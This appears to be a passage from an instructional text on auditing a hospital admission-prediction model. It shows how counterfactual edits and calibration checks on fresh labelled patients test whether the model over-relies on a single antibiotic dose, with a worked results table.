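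That suspicion has two parts, which need different tests. The first is whether the model depends on the antibiotic, and altered cases can test this without true labels. The developer draws 200 patients at random from those who didn't get the antibiotic and whom the model would send home, adds the drug to each record and reruns the model. This is the same calculation as the spurious score of Adebayo and colleagues. If 120 predictions change to "admitted", and adding another drug of similar frequency changes only ten, the antibiotic has a strong effect of its own on the predictions. Some of the altered records may be unrealistic, so it is worth checking that the effect also appears in records that resemble those of real patients.

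The antibiotic may be a good sign that a patient is seriously ill, so a strong effect isn't a fault in itself. To find out whether the scores are too high for patients with a single dose, the developer needs fresh cases with true labels. The developer writes down the expected result first, then draws 100 patients with a single dose and 100 with a full course from data that nobody has inspected. The samples must include correct predictions as well as errors, and they must exclude patient 2, whose case prompted the idea. The results might look like this.

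| Patients | Mean score | Admitted | 95% interval for admission rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single dose | 0.80 | 45 of 100 | 36% to 55% |
| Full course | 0.82 | 81 of 100 | 72% to 87% |

The scores fit the patients with a full course but are far too high for those with a single dose. Ten patients would not have been enough to show this convincingly. If six out of ten had been admitted, the rate would have been well below 0.80, but six or fewer would be admitted about 12% of the time even if the model were calibrated.

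The two tests can also disagree. If adding the antibiotic changes many predictions but the scores match the outcomes in both groups, the model's reliance on the drug does no harm at this hospital. It might do harm at a hospital where doctors prescribe the drug more freely, so the developer should repeat the second test there. If adding the antibiotic changes almost no predictions but the scores for single-dose patients are still too high, the error has some other cause, and the explanation for patient 2 was misleading.

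Given the results in the table, the obvious correction is to add a feature that separates single doses from full courses. To find out whether this worked, the developer has to test the retrained model on patients nobody has looked at yet, because the 200 patients with the antibiotic have already influenced the model.
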